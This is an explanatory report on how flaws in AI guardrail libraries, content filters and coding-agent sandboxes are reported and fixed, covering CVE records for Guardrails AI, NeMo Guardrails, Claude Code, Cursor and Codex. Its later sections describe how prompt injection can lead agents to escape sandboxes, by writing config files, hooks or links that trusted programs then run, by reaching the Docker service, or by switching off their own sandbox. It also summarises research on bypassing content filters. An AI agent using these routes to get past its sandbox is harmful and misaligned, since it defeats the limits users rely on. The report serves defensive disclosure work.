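# How flaws in AI guardrails, content filters and agent sandboxes are reported, tracked and fixed

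## What AI safety tools do and how software flaws are normally disclosed

AI safety tools are programs that developers place around an AI model to control its inputs, its outputs and what it can do on a computer. They include guardrail libraries, content filters, command filters and agent sandboxes. Companies that build products on AI models rely on these tools much as they do on firewalls or login systems, and the tools have flaws of their own.

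Ordinary software has an established process for handling flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes it. Since 1999, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given published flaws identifiers such as CVE-2026-25725. This process developed around code with version numbers. Some AI safety tools are code of this kind, but others are trained models running on somebody else's servers.

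### The controls around a coding agent

Suppose a small company sells a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and change software. A programmer installs it on her laptop and asks it to fix a bug that a customer reported on a public issue tracker. The agent fetches the bug report and a web page about a code library, then sends both, along with the programmer's request, to a model that another company hosts. The model returns text that includes a command, such as one to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the agent runs the command on the laptop, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the tests pass.

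Anyone can write on a public issue tracker, so the issue description may contain a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows).

The application developer, the company that built the agent, can add a guardrail library to its code to check what goes into and comes out of the model. NVIDIA publishes an open-source one called NeMo Guardrails, a Python package that intercepts inputs and outputs, applies checks that the developer configures, and blocks or changes content that breaks the developer's policies. Guardrails AI's *What is Guardrails?* describes "validators", each of which tests for one type of risk. A developer combines several of them into a guard on the input or the output. In the example, the library would check the customer's description before the agent sends it on, and check the model's reply before the agent acts on it. The library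 runs inside the agent and arrives on the laptop as one of many software packages, each with a version number.

A guardrail library often relies on a content filter to judge text. The filter is a classifier, usually a trained model, that blocks harmful requests or outputs. OpenAI describes traditional filters as built from thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content curated by people. The classifier typically estimates the probability that a new text is harmful, and its operator chooses the score at which to block it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this choice as a trade-off in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), because a filter tuned to catch more harmful material also tends to refuse more harmless requests.

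Model providers run content filters on their own servers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that a set of classification models checks both the prompt and the reply for every model its Azure cloud service sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two stages. A lightweight check on the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of use. It also states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Developers can also run a filter model on their own graphics processors, such as the one described in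 OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

The remaining two controls deal with commands. A command filter inspects a command an agent tries to run and allows or blocks it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that deny a command, ask for confirmation or allow it. The program checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the rules. A prompt injection may change what the model attempts, but it does not change the rules.

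Some command filters are classifiers. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. Users had been approving 97% of the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

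An agent sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and commands an AI agent can reach. The operating system blocks forbidden actions however the command is written, so a sandbox, unlike a command filter, does not depend on interpreting the command correctly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command in the Claude Code sandbox can by default write only inside the current working folder, though it can read most of the computer. Its network traffic passes through a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains. The user has to switch this sandbox on. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox under its default permissions, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the default mode for local work keeps network access off. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical limits, from the approval policy,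 which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them.

A sandbox may also cover less than a user expects. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to the shell commands the agent runs, but not to the agent's own file tools and add-ons. Anthropic tells users who want to isolate those as well to run the whole program inside a container or a similar wrapper.

| Control | Where it sits in the example | Who operates it |
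| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail library | Inside the agent program, before and after each call to the model | The application developer |
| Content filter | On the servers that host the model, checking prompt and reply | Usually the model provider; sometimes the application developer |
| Command filter | Between the model's reply and the laptop's command line | The application developer supplies it; the programmer or her employer sets the rules |
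| Agent sandbox | On the laptop, around the running command | The application developer supplies it; the programmer or her employer sets the limits |

### Software bugs, enforcement failures and filter misses

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw in an AI system as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition is deliberately broad, but for safety tools it helps to divide flaws into types, because what counts as a repair depends on what went wrong.

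Here, a *software bug* is a coding error in a safety tool that lets an attacker harm the system running it. For example, the guardrail library in the coding agent might mishandle a certain kind of malformed document. An attacker could attach such a document to the issue tracker. When the agent fetches the document and the library opens it to check it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's laptop. This kind of error is not specific to AI and would be just as serious in an image viewer.

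An *enforcement failure* occurs when a safety tool does not enforce a limit that its documentation says it enforces. Suppose the documentation for the agent's sandbox says that commands can write only inside the project folder, but a command run in the sandbox changes a file in the programmer's home folder. The sandbox itself did no damage, but the programmer was relying on it to block that change.

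A *filter miss* occurs when a content filter runs as built but fails to recognise some harmful input or output. For example, the filter scores the customer's description, which contains a prompt injection, as an ordinary complaint about software and passes it to the model. Operators expect some misses and measure them as a rate. When the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the auto mode classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for real traffic, since the attacks were designed to find weak spots.

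Whether a loss of protection counts as an enforcement failure depends heavily on what the maker has documented. Claude Code's sandbox sometimes cannot start, for example because a required component is missing. By default, the program then shows a warning and runs commands with no sandbox. Anthropic documents this behavior, so it is a design choice. An administrator can change a setting to make Claude Code stop instead, and if commands still ran unsandboxed with that setting on, that would be an enforcement failure. Anthropic also states that a rule against a shell command covers the form in which Claude usually writes it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A command that gets past the rule in another form therefore breaks no promise, even if the person who wrote the rule assumed it would be blocked.

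### The ordinary route from report to update

The malformed-document bug shows how disclosure normally runs. Say that a security researcher finds it in version 2.4.0 of the guardrail library.

The researcher first sends the library's maintainers a private report with the version, the conditions and enough detail to reproduce the fault. The maintainers reproduce it and work out which earlier versions share it. The two sides then agree on an embargo, commonly ninety days, during which neither publishes the fault while the maintainers prepare a fix. No single authority imposes this procedure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists notification, an embargo, an agreed publication date and an advisory among the usual elements of a disclosure policy, but the program requires no particular policy.

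During the embargo, the maintainers write the fix, prepare version 2.4.1 and obtain a CVE ID, the public identifier for this one vulnerability. CVE IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that the CVE Program allows to assign them within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software makers covering their own products. Others are research groups, bug bounty companies or national response teams. The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. It decides whether there is a vulnerability, roughly a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm. The CVE Program recommends assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists.

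On the agreed day the maintainers release version 2.4.1 and publish a security advisory, a notice naming the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Many open-source projects do this on GitHub, a code-hosting site where maintainers can draft an advisory in private, request a CVE ID from GitHub's own CNA and publish the result in a searchable database. The advisory usually carries a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on how an attack works and what damage it can do. The score describes the vulnerability in general, not the risk to any particular user.

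The CVE Program requires the CNA to publish a matching CVE record within 72 hours of making the CVE ID public. The record must identify at least one affected product, describe the vulnerability and link to a public source about it. It should also name the fixed versions.

Other databases build on these records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and standardised product names to many of them. OSV, an open-source database that Google launched in 2021, lists vulnerabilities in open-source packages by package name and exact version, in a format that programs can read.

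That format matters because most developers never read advisories one by one. They run a scanner, a program that compares the packages in their project with the databases. In the example, the scanner finds version 2.4.0 of the guardrail library inside the coding agent and alerts the company that sells the agent. The company is a downstream user, meaning it relies on a safety tool made by someone else. It moves to 2.4.1, tests the agent and ships a new release, which the programmer must install before she is safe. Both updates fall under one identifier because the CVE Program does not count the agent's switch to a repaired library as a second vulnerability. If the maintainers had released 2.4.1 as a silent fix, with no advisory or clear release note, the scanner would probably have had no record to match, and the company might have stayed on 2.4.0 for months.

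### What the process takes for granted

Every step in that sequence depends on the guardrail library being a named product with one set of maintainers, so that the researcher knows whom to write to. A jailbreak, however, may work against models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the person who discovers such a flaw has to report it to each company separately.

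The library also has version numbers, which the advisory can list and the scanner can compare. So does an agent sandbox that is part of an installed program. A filter on a provider's servers may change without the application developer seeing any version number. CVE records can cover services that are only hosted, but the developer's scanner has no installed copy to check.

The maintainers could confirm the bug and test the repair with the same document, because it triggered the bug every time. A filter miss may be just as repeatable for one exact text, but the provider also needs to know how many other harmful texts would get through, and cannot learn that from a single example. Repairs to a filter can also be incomplete and cause new misses. After Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about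 half of the attacks it had previously missed, but Anthropic reports that it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Finally, the bug had a fix that users could install. A developer who hosts a filter model can also download a new one. But when a provider retrains the filter on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and learn about the change only if the provider tells them.

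## What has been published about flaws in guardrail libraries and content filters

Guardrail libraries have a fuller public record of flaws than content filters, largely because developers install them as packages with version numbers. The most detailed entries are for guardrails-ai, the Python package from the company Guardrails AI. At least four CVE IDs cover flaws in the package, two from 2024 and two from 2026. The known flaws in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails appear mostly in commercial databases and release notes. Researchers who get past content filters tend to publish papers and blog posts.

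### The Guardrails AI vulnerabilities

Guardrails AI invented a file format called RAIL, which developers use to specify the form a model's output must take. RAIL is based on XML, a common way of marking up data with tags. Both of the 2024 vulnerabilities came from the way the library read RAIL files.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), an advisory in the code-hosting company's public database, describes a flaw in the Guardrails AI library. The advisory is dated July 21, 2024. The library uses RAIL files, which are written in XML. An XML document can refer to other files, and the library did not properly restrict these references. A developer who loaded a RAIL file from an outside source could therefore leak data from internal files. The flaw affected every version before 0.5.0, which contains the fix. GitLab lists its severity as medium, with a CVSS score of 5.9, and links to research by the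 software company JFrog.

The second flaw was more serious. Leo Ring, a research intern at the AI security company HiddenLayer, found that the library ran part of a RAIL file as Python code. Loading a malicious file was enough to run an attacker's code on the victim's device. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) suggests a victim might find such a file recommended on a forum or in a code repository. HiddenLayer scored the flaw, CVE-2024-45858, at 7.8 (high), and Guardrails AI fixed it in version 0.5.10.

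The disclosure took 72 days. HiddenLayer contacted several administrators on July 8, 2024 and one more the next day. On July 16, Guardrails AI replied with an email address for the report. HiddenLayer's timeline has no further entry until September 6, when HiddenLayer made a final attempt to get in touch before its planned disclosure date. Guardrails AI answered the same day and asked how best to handle the matter. It shipped the fix on September 17, and HiddenLayer published on September 18. HiddenLayer is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could assign the CVE ID itself. GCVE (2024), a European vulnerability database, lists the ID as reserved on September 10.

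The third flaw concerns the Guardrails Hub, an online collection of validators. When a developer installed a validator, the library ran a setup script specified by the downloaded package without first checking the script. Anyone who could publish a malicious package on the Hub could run code on the machine of whoever installed it. MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE Program, reserved an ID for this flaw on March 9, 2026, according to Arawa's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) gives May 12 as the publication date.

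It is hard to tell from the public entries whether Guardrails AI has fixed this flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) scores it at 9.8 (critical), lists every version up to 0.6.7 as affected, and in mid-June still listed no solution. By then Guardrails AI had released many later versions, including 0.6.8 and 0.10.0. Version 0.6.8 may contain a fix, or 0.6.7 may be the last version that anyone tested. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry from the Python community's advisory database, also gives 0.6.7 as the last affected version and names no fixed one. A scanner that uses either entry would raise no alert for 0.10.0, even if the flaw is still there.

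The fourth entry, CVE-2026-45758, covers a malicious release, not a coding error by the maintainers. In May 2026 an attacker published version 0.10.1 of the package, which was malicious, on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software.

| CVE ID | Published | Class | CVSS score | Affected versions | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-6961 | July 21, 2024 | Unrestricted references to outside files in XML | 5.9 | Before 0.5.0 | 0.5.0 |
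| CVE-2024-45858 | September 18, 2024 | Code execution from a configuration file | 7.8 | 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-31233 | May 12, 2026 | Code injection during validator installation | 9.8 | Up to 0.6.7 | None listed |
| CVE-2026-45758 | June 5, 2026 | Embedded malicious code | 9.6 | 0.10.1 only | 0.10.2, or a return to 0.10.0 |

All four entries concern harm to the computer that runs the library. None of them describes a validator that let harmful text through.

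### How records of the same flaw disagree

The table gives one set of affected versions for CVE-2024-45858, but a developer who looked the flaw up could find several.

| Source | Versions counted as affected | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenLayer's advisory | 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 | 7.8 |
| HiddenLayer's CVE record | 0.2.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.10 | 7.8 |
| Data that a US agency added to the CVE record | 0.2.9 up to and including 0.5.10 | No score |
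| Python advisory database, as shown by OSV | 0.2.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.10 | 8.8 |

The first two rows both come from HiddenLayer, but its advisory lists affected versions only up to 0.5.0, while its CVE record also covers the nine releases from 0.5.1 to 0.5.9. HiddenLayer doesn't explain the difference, though 0.5.0 may have been the newest release when Ring found the flaw. Someone running 0.5.5 who read only the advisory could have concluded that they were safe. Version 0.5.0 also fixed the earlier XML flaw, so a developer who moved to exactly that version in July 2024 to get the fix was still vulnerable to this one.

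The third row has the opposite error. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds its own assessments to many CVE records. GCVE shows that CISA counted version 0.5.10 as affected, although Guardrails AI had told HiddenLayer that this version contained the fix. The CVE description may have caused the mistake, since "up to 0.5.10" can be read as including or excluding 0.5.10 itself. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31815 · Guardrails Ai · Guardrails Ai Guardrails Framework* (2024) also counts 0.5.10 as affected. In that entry, last updated three days after the patch came out, the security company advised users to consider disabling XML validation until a patch became available.

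The two CVSS scores differ only in the attack vector. HiddenLayer classed the attack as local because the victim has to open a file on their own machine, while the 8.8 score is based on an attack over a network.

OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), which OSV generated from the CVE record, identifies the software by its source-code repository and gives September 18, 2024 as the publication date. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), the Python database's entry for the same flaw, identifies the software by its PyPI package name and dates from July 7, 2026, almost 22 months later. The first entry's list of affected versions omits 0.4.0, which the second includes.

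Developers had other sources of warning during those 22 months. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) gives the September 2024 date and the correct range of affected versions, and advises upgrading to 0.5.10. But a scanner that relied only on the Python database would have had no entry to match until the summer of 2026.

NVD could in principle have settled some of these differences with its own product data and scores. But it marked CVE-2024-45858 as "Deferred", which means it does not currently plan to analyse the record. It gave CVE-2026-31233 the same status, according to Arawa.

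### The malicious release of May 2026

The attack on Guardrails AI was part of a larger campaign by the hacking group TeamPCP, which used a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports that the group published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. The campaign's targets included software from TanStack, UiPath and Mistral AI.

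Public sources give the following sequence of events for guardrails-ai. Times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, so some accounts date the first events to May 11.

- May 12, about 01:00: The attacker publishes version 0.10.1 on PyPI.
- May 12, about 03:00: Security researchers have identified the malicious code, roughly two hours after publication. PyPI quarantines the project, which stops people from installing it. At about 03:05 the software security company SafeDep names the version publicly in an update to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026).
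- May 12, 05:49: An entry for 0.10.1 appears in an open database of malicious packages, which OSV republishes as OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026). It warns that the package steals credentials and tries to spread to every other package it can reach.
- May 12: Guardrails AI publishes an official advisory, according to the security company Gurucul.
- May 13, 06:54: GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserves CVE-2026-45758. Guardrails AI has announced that at 21:00 it will cancel all API keys for the Guardrails Hub and for Snowglobe, another of its services.
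- May 19: GitHub adds a reviewed copy of the advisory to its database, which OSV republishes as OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026).
- June 5, 19:35: GitHub publishes the CVE record, MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). NVD receives it within an hour. Its change history lists that receipt and no analysis by its own staff.
- June 8: CISA adds its assessment to the CVE record.

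The public warning in the malicious-package database appeared less than five hours after the attack, and the CVE record more than three weeks after. PyPI had blocked the package on the first night, so by June 5 nobody needed the record to avoid installing 0.10.1. The record could still help organisations discover that they had installed that version earlier, which mattered because a thief can use stolen credentials long after the victim removes the package.

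The CVE record may also have been published after the CVE Program's deadline. OSV's copy of the GitHub advisory, last modified on May 19, already contains the CVE ID. If the ID became public that day, the record was published 17 days later, while the program allows 72 hours.

Guardrails AI told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as potentially compromised. It told them to replace every credential accessible from that computer, such as cloud keys and GitHub tokens, and to check their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they had not created. There was no newer clean version at first, so the company told users to go back to 0.10.0, which they had to install from GitHub instead of PyPI while the quarantine lasted. The CVE record later listed 0.10.2 as an alternative to 0.10.0.

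The company also reported that it had seen no requests to its infrastructure from the malicious version and no evidence that user data had left through its systems. This is reassuring about the company's own servers, but it gives little information about what the malicious code took from users' computers, because stolen credentials would not need to pass through Guardrails AI.

As with the 2024 flaw, the databases soon disagreed:

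- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), the Python database's entry, marks every version from the first release to 0.10.1 as affected. A scanner using that range would flag 0.10.0, the version that the maintainers recommended. The entry's itemised list of versions contains 0.10.0 but leaves out 0.10.1, the only malicious one.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) still stated on June 6 that no solution was available, a day after the CVE record had named 0.10.2.
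- GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* includes a second entry for malware in guardrails-ai. It dates the attack to May 19, blames a compromised account on npm, the package index for JavaScript, and advises users to clear their npm cache. Guardrails-ai is a Python package, so the text probably came from an advisory about other packages in the campaign.
- The advisory that GitHub's database published on May 19 still urged users to replace their API keys before the cancellation on May 13.

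CISA's assessment in MITRE's record lists exploitation as "none", even though the entry describes an attack already carried out. The field records evidence that attackers are exploiting a weakness, so it doesn't fit well with a package that was itself the attack.

### NeMo Guardrails in commercial databases and release notes

NVIDIA's library has had at least one comparable software bug. Snyk, which sells vulnerability scanning, lists a high-severity directory traversal flaw in versions before 0.9.1 on its page *nemoguardrails vulnerabilities*. Directory traversal lets someone reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use. NVIDIA's notes for 0.9.1 mention a fix for a "directory traversal bug" in one short line. A later line in the same list mentions a correction to a "path traversal check", which suggests that the first fix needed more work.

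Another commercial database, run by the company Safety, appears to list the same flaw. Its entry, *PVE-2024-72352* (2024), is dated July 24, 2024 and uses the company's own numbering. Neither Snyk's listing nor Safety's gives a CVE ID, so a developer whose scanner used only CVE records would not have been alerted to the flaw, while a paying customer of either company could have been.

Safety also has an older entry, *PVE-2024-64722* (2024), dated January 31, 2024. It points to the release in which NVIDIA added support for Llama Guard, Meta's content filter model. The last item in that release's list of fixes, in a changelog that Safety reproduces, probably prompted the entry. It mentions security issues involving file paths built from uncontrolled data and information exposed through an error. Safety shows its description of the flaw and the affected versions only to people who create an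 account.

Other NeMo Guardrails fixes concern the library's main job, which is to apply checks, which NVIDIA calls "rails", and act on the results. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists two such fixes in version 0.18.0, from November 6, 2025, both for rails that run in parallel. When one of these rails found a policy violation, the library did not always set the flag that makes it stop. NVIDIA does not describe the consequences, but a request that had failed a check could presumably have continued.

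NVIDIA admitted a flaw more clearly in 2026, when its *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 reported that the library had been treating unreadable verdicts from a content-safety model as successful checks. The application could then go ahead as though the filter had approved the text. The library now reports an error instead. The next patch, 0.24.1, fixed the parsing of replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 model, so unreadable verdicts were a practical problem.

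Version 0.24.0 fixed two similar faults. When a check on streamed output crashes, the library now blocks the output ("fails closed"). When a developer asks the library's server to run checks that cannot apply to the messages supplied, the server now returns an error instead of silently reporting a pass.

These look like enforcement failures, at least where a developer's documentation said the checks would run. NVIDIA lists them under "Documentation and Behavior Fixes", without a severity rating or a range of affected versions. The crash on streamed output involves the IORails component, which first appeared in version 0.21.0 in March 2026, so that fault is probably no older. Downstream users have to work this out from several sets of release notes. Automated scanners have no advisory to check against, and Snyk showed no known vulnerabilities for 0.17.0, the last version before NVIDIA fixed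 the parallel rails.

### Reports of content filter bypasses

Public reports of filter bypasses usually come from the researchers who found them. In April 2025 William Hackett and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, published the research paper *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They reported that they could evade six detection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. They published the work without a CVE ID.

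The security company Robust Intelligence had already published a similar report on Meta's filter, Prompt Guard, in a July 2024 blog post that described a bypass. The company had told Meta, which was working on a fix. In April 2025 Meta released a successor model, Prompt Guard 2, with changes meant to make evasion harder. The blog post had no CVE ID either.

Hosting is only part of the explanation. Prompt Shield runs on Microsoft's servers, but developers download Prompt Guard and run it themselves, so an advisory could have named the affected model and its replacement. Neither report could identify one faulty line of code whose repair would end the problem.

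Papers and advisories also have different readers. Researchers can learn from a paper how well a class of filters withstood certain attacks when tested. A company that uses Prompt Shield needs to know whether Microsoft has changed the filter since then, and a paper can't provide those updates.

These cases only partly support the common view that bugs which harm the host get CVE IDs while failures to filter get papers and blog posts. All four Guardrails AI entries involve harm to the host, and the two filter failures were described in papers or blog posts. But the directory traversal bug in NeMo Guardrails could also have harmed the host, and it reached commercial databases without a visible CVE ID. The cases are too few to show why. One difference is that HiddenLayer, the outside company that found CVE-2024-45858, could assign an ID itself and had a reason to publish, whereas the main public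 source for the NeMo fixes is NVIDIA's own release notes.

The common view also leaves out failures such as the unreadable verdicts in NeMo Guardrails. These flaws were in ordinary code with numbered versions, and NVIDIA could fix them with an update, so an advisory would have been easy to write. But because they weakened a protection without directly damaging the computer, they appeared in a few lines of a changelog instead.

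## What has been published about flaws in agent sandboxes

Flaws that weaken a protection are better documented publicly for agent sandboxes than for guardrail libraries. When a sandbox fails, an agent that has read a prompt injection may run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, and CVE records have always covered that kind of damage. In 2026 GitHub, as the CNA, published records for at least three sandbox flaws in Claude Code and two in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

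### The main advisories of 2026

The table lists four of these records and one fix to Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent. The last column gives the limit each tool failed to enforce.

| Product and CVE ID | Published in 2026 | Fixed in | CVSS 4.0 / 3.1 | CNA | Limit that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725 | February 6 | 2.1.2 | 7.7 / 10.0 | GitHub | Sandboxed code cannot change the agent's settings |
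| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | April 21 | 2.1.64 | 7.7 / 10.0 | GitHub | Writing stays inside the project folder |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-48124 | June 15 | 3.0.0 | 8.5 / none | GitHub | Commands set by a project need the user's approval |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | June 29 | 2.1.163 | 7.7 / 8.8 | GitHub | Sandboxed work cannot alter the user's home folder |
| Codex CLI, no CVE ID as of July 20 | July, by the finder | 0.95.0 | "High", no score | None | Only harmless commands skip approval |

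CVE-2026-25725 affected every version of Claude Code before 2.1.2. According to GCVE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the Linux sandbox left one of the program's settings files unprotected in some circumstances. Code inside the sandbox could put commands in that file, and Claude Code would run them outside the sandbox the next time it started.

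The April flaw let a sandboxed command and Claude Code together write almost anywhere, though neither could write outside the project folder alone. OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, explains that the sandboxed command could create a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. Claude Code, which runs outside the sandbox, then followed the link when it wrote a file. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get the agent to read a prompt injection.

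CVE-2026-55607 involved worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project managed with the version-control program Git. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) describes how confusion over file paths let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder and so run code outside the macOS sandbox. The user first had to download a malicious project and run Claude Code on it.

The worktree flaw first appeared in version 2.1.38, after Anthropic had fixed the February flaw in 2.1.2. It was already present when Anthropic fixed the April flaw in 2.1.64, and it remained for about a hundred more version numbers. Even users who installed each security update promptly had a vulnerable sandbox for much of the spring.

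The Cursor flaw came from the editor's support for Claude's configuration format. GCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) records that a project could contain "hooks", commands that run automatically at a set moment, and that Cursor ran them without asking the user specifically about them. Either the project's creator or the agent itself could add the hooks. The record lists every version before 3.0.0 as affected. Pillar Security, whose researchers found the flaw, lists only version 2.4.37 in *The Hook Was Already in the Workspace*, possibly because that was the version they tested.

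Pillar also found the Codex CLI flaw, and its account is the main public source on the fix. The flaw was in a command filter, not in the sandbox around it. The filter let certain commands run without approval because their names looked harmless, without checking how options and project settings could change what those commands did. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) list the flaw in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* as patched in version 0.95.0 and "awaiting CVE". OpenAI paid them a bounty for a high-severity bug.

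GitHub scored each of the three Claude Code flaws 7.7. NVD gave the February flaw the maximum score of 10.0, and Intruder, a security company that displays both sets of scores, shows 8.8 for the worktree flaw. A team that prioritizes patches by score could therefore treat the same flaw as serious or as an emergency, depending on which database the team uses.

Most Claude Code users probably never had to make that decision. Anthropic said in its notice for the February flaw, reproduced in OSV's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), that anyone on standard automatic updates had already received the fix. It said the same in its April and June notices. This is an advantage over the guardrail libraries, where a fix has to pass through the company that built the application. Organisations that hold their software at a fixed version still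 need the advisories, which can spread slowly. OSV's copy of the February notice dates from about 80 minutes after the CVE record, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) is dated July 24, 25 days after the record for the worktree flaw.

### How agents get past a working sandbox

In most of these cases, the operating system correctly enforced the sandbox's rules on the agent. The problem arose when a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on something the agent had written.

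In the earlier example of the programmer with the coding agent, the sandbox has to let the agent write in the project folder so that it can fix the bug. But the folder also holds files that control how other programs build the project, which tests they run and which tools they start. The programmer's code editor runs outside the sandbox and reads some of these files automatically. If a prompt injection leads the agent to put an attacker's command in one of them, the editor runs that command with the programmer's own permissions, even though the agent stayed within its limits.

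Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. Sandboxes usually control the first two, but the researchers say the most interesting failures occur in the third. Pillar sells a product that monitors this layer, so it has a commercial reason to stress it, but the vendors' own advisories support the description. Anthropic's account of the April flaw matches it almost exactly.

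The trusted program often comes from the same company as the sandbox. Claude Code acted on the unsafe settings in the February case and followed the link in the April case, and Cursor ran the hooks. These flaws are easier to repair because the vendor controls both the program and the sandbox. In an earlier Cursor flaw, the program outside the sandbox was Git, which Cursor's developers do not control. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how an agent could write to Git settings that Cursor had not properly protected, and Git would then run the attacker's code without any action by the user. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5.

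Protecting the files that one program trusts does little to stop attacks through other programs. Pillar later reported another way out of Cursor's sandbox through Git, in which the project's Git data was stored somewhere the sandbox's path rules did not cover. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. A vendor could block the agent from editing any configuration file, but developers often want it to edit build settings. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the user before an agent changes a file that can trigger commands, and running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The first suggestion would bring back the approval prompts that sandboxes were partly meant to reduce.

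Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, another security company, found weaknesses across the same group of products. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, they report recurring problems in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot that let attackers cross trust boundaries.

In September 2026, The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported a flaw in DeepSeek Harness, a program for running AI agents. Text supplied by an attacker could lead an agent to switch off its own sandbox without the user's approval, so the attacker did not need a trusted program outside the sandbox. The flaw is fixed in releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onward.

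### Pillar's seven disclosures

Pillar published its findings over several days starting July 20, 2026. They cover Cursor, Codex, and Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and coding tool Antigravity. In four of the seven findings, a program outside the sandbox ran something from a file the agent had written. The other three involved the Codex command filter, a set of macOS features that Antigravity's sandbox had not blocked, and access to Docker.

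Docker is software that runs programs in isolated containers. On many developers' computers it has a background service with wide powers, and an agent that can send requests to this service can have it do things that the agent's own sandbox forbids. Three products shared this problem, and the responses differed:

| Finding | Product | Vendor's response | Identifier as of July 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
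| Hooks supplied by a project | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 | CVE-2026-48124 |
| Git data outside the path rules | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 | Awaiting CVE ID |
| Python tools altered by the agent | Cursor | Fixed | GitHub advisory |
| Command filter that trusted names | Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.95.0, bounty paid | Awaiting CVE ID |
| Access to the Docker service | Cursor | Apparently fixed | GitHub advisory |
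| Access to the Docker service | Codex | Paid, marked informational | CVE ID declined |
| Access to the Docker service | Gemini CLI | Pointed to its documentation | None listed |
| Gaps in the macOS sandbox | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, severity lowered | None listed |
| Task file that the editor ran | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, severity lowered | None listed |

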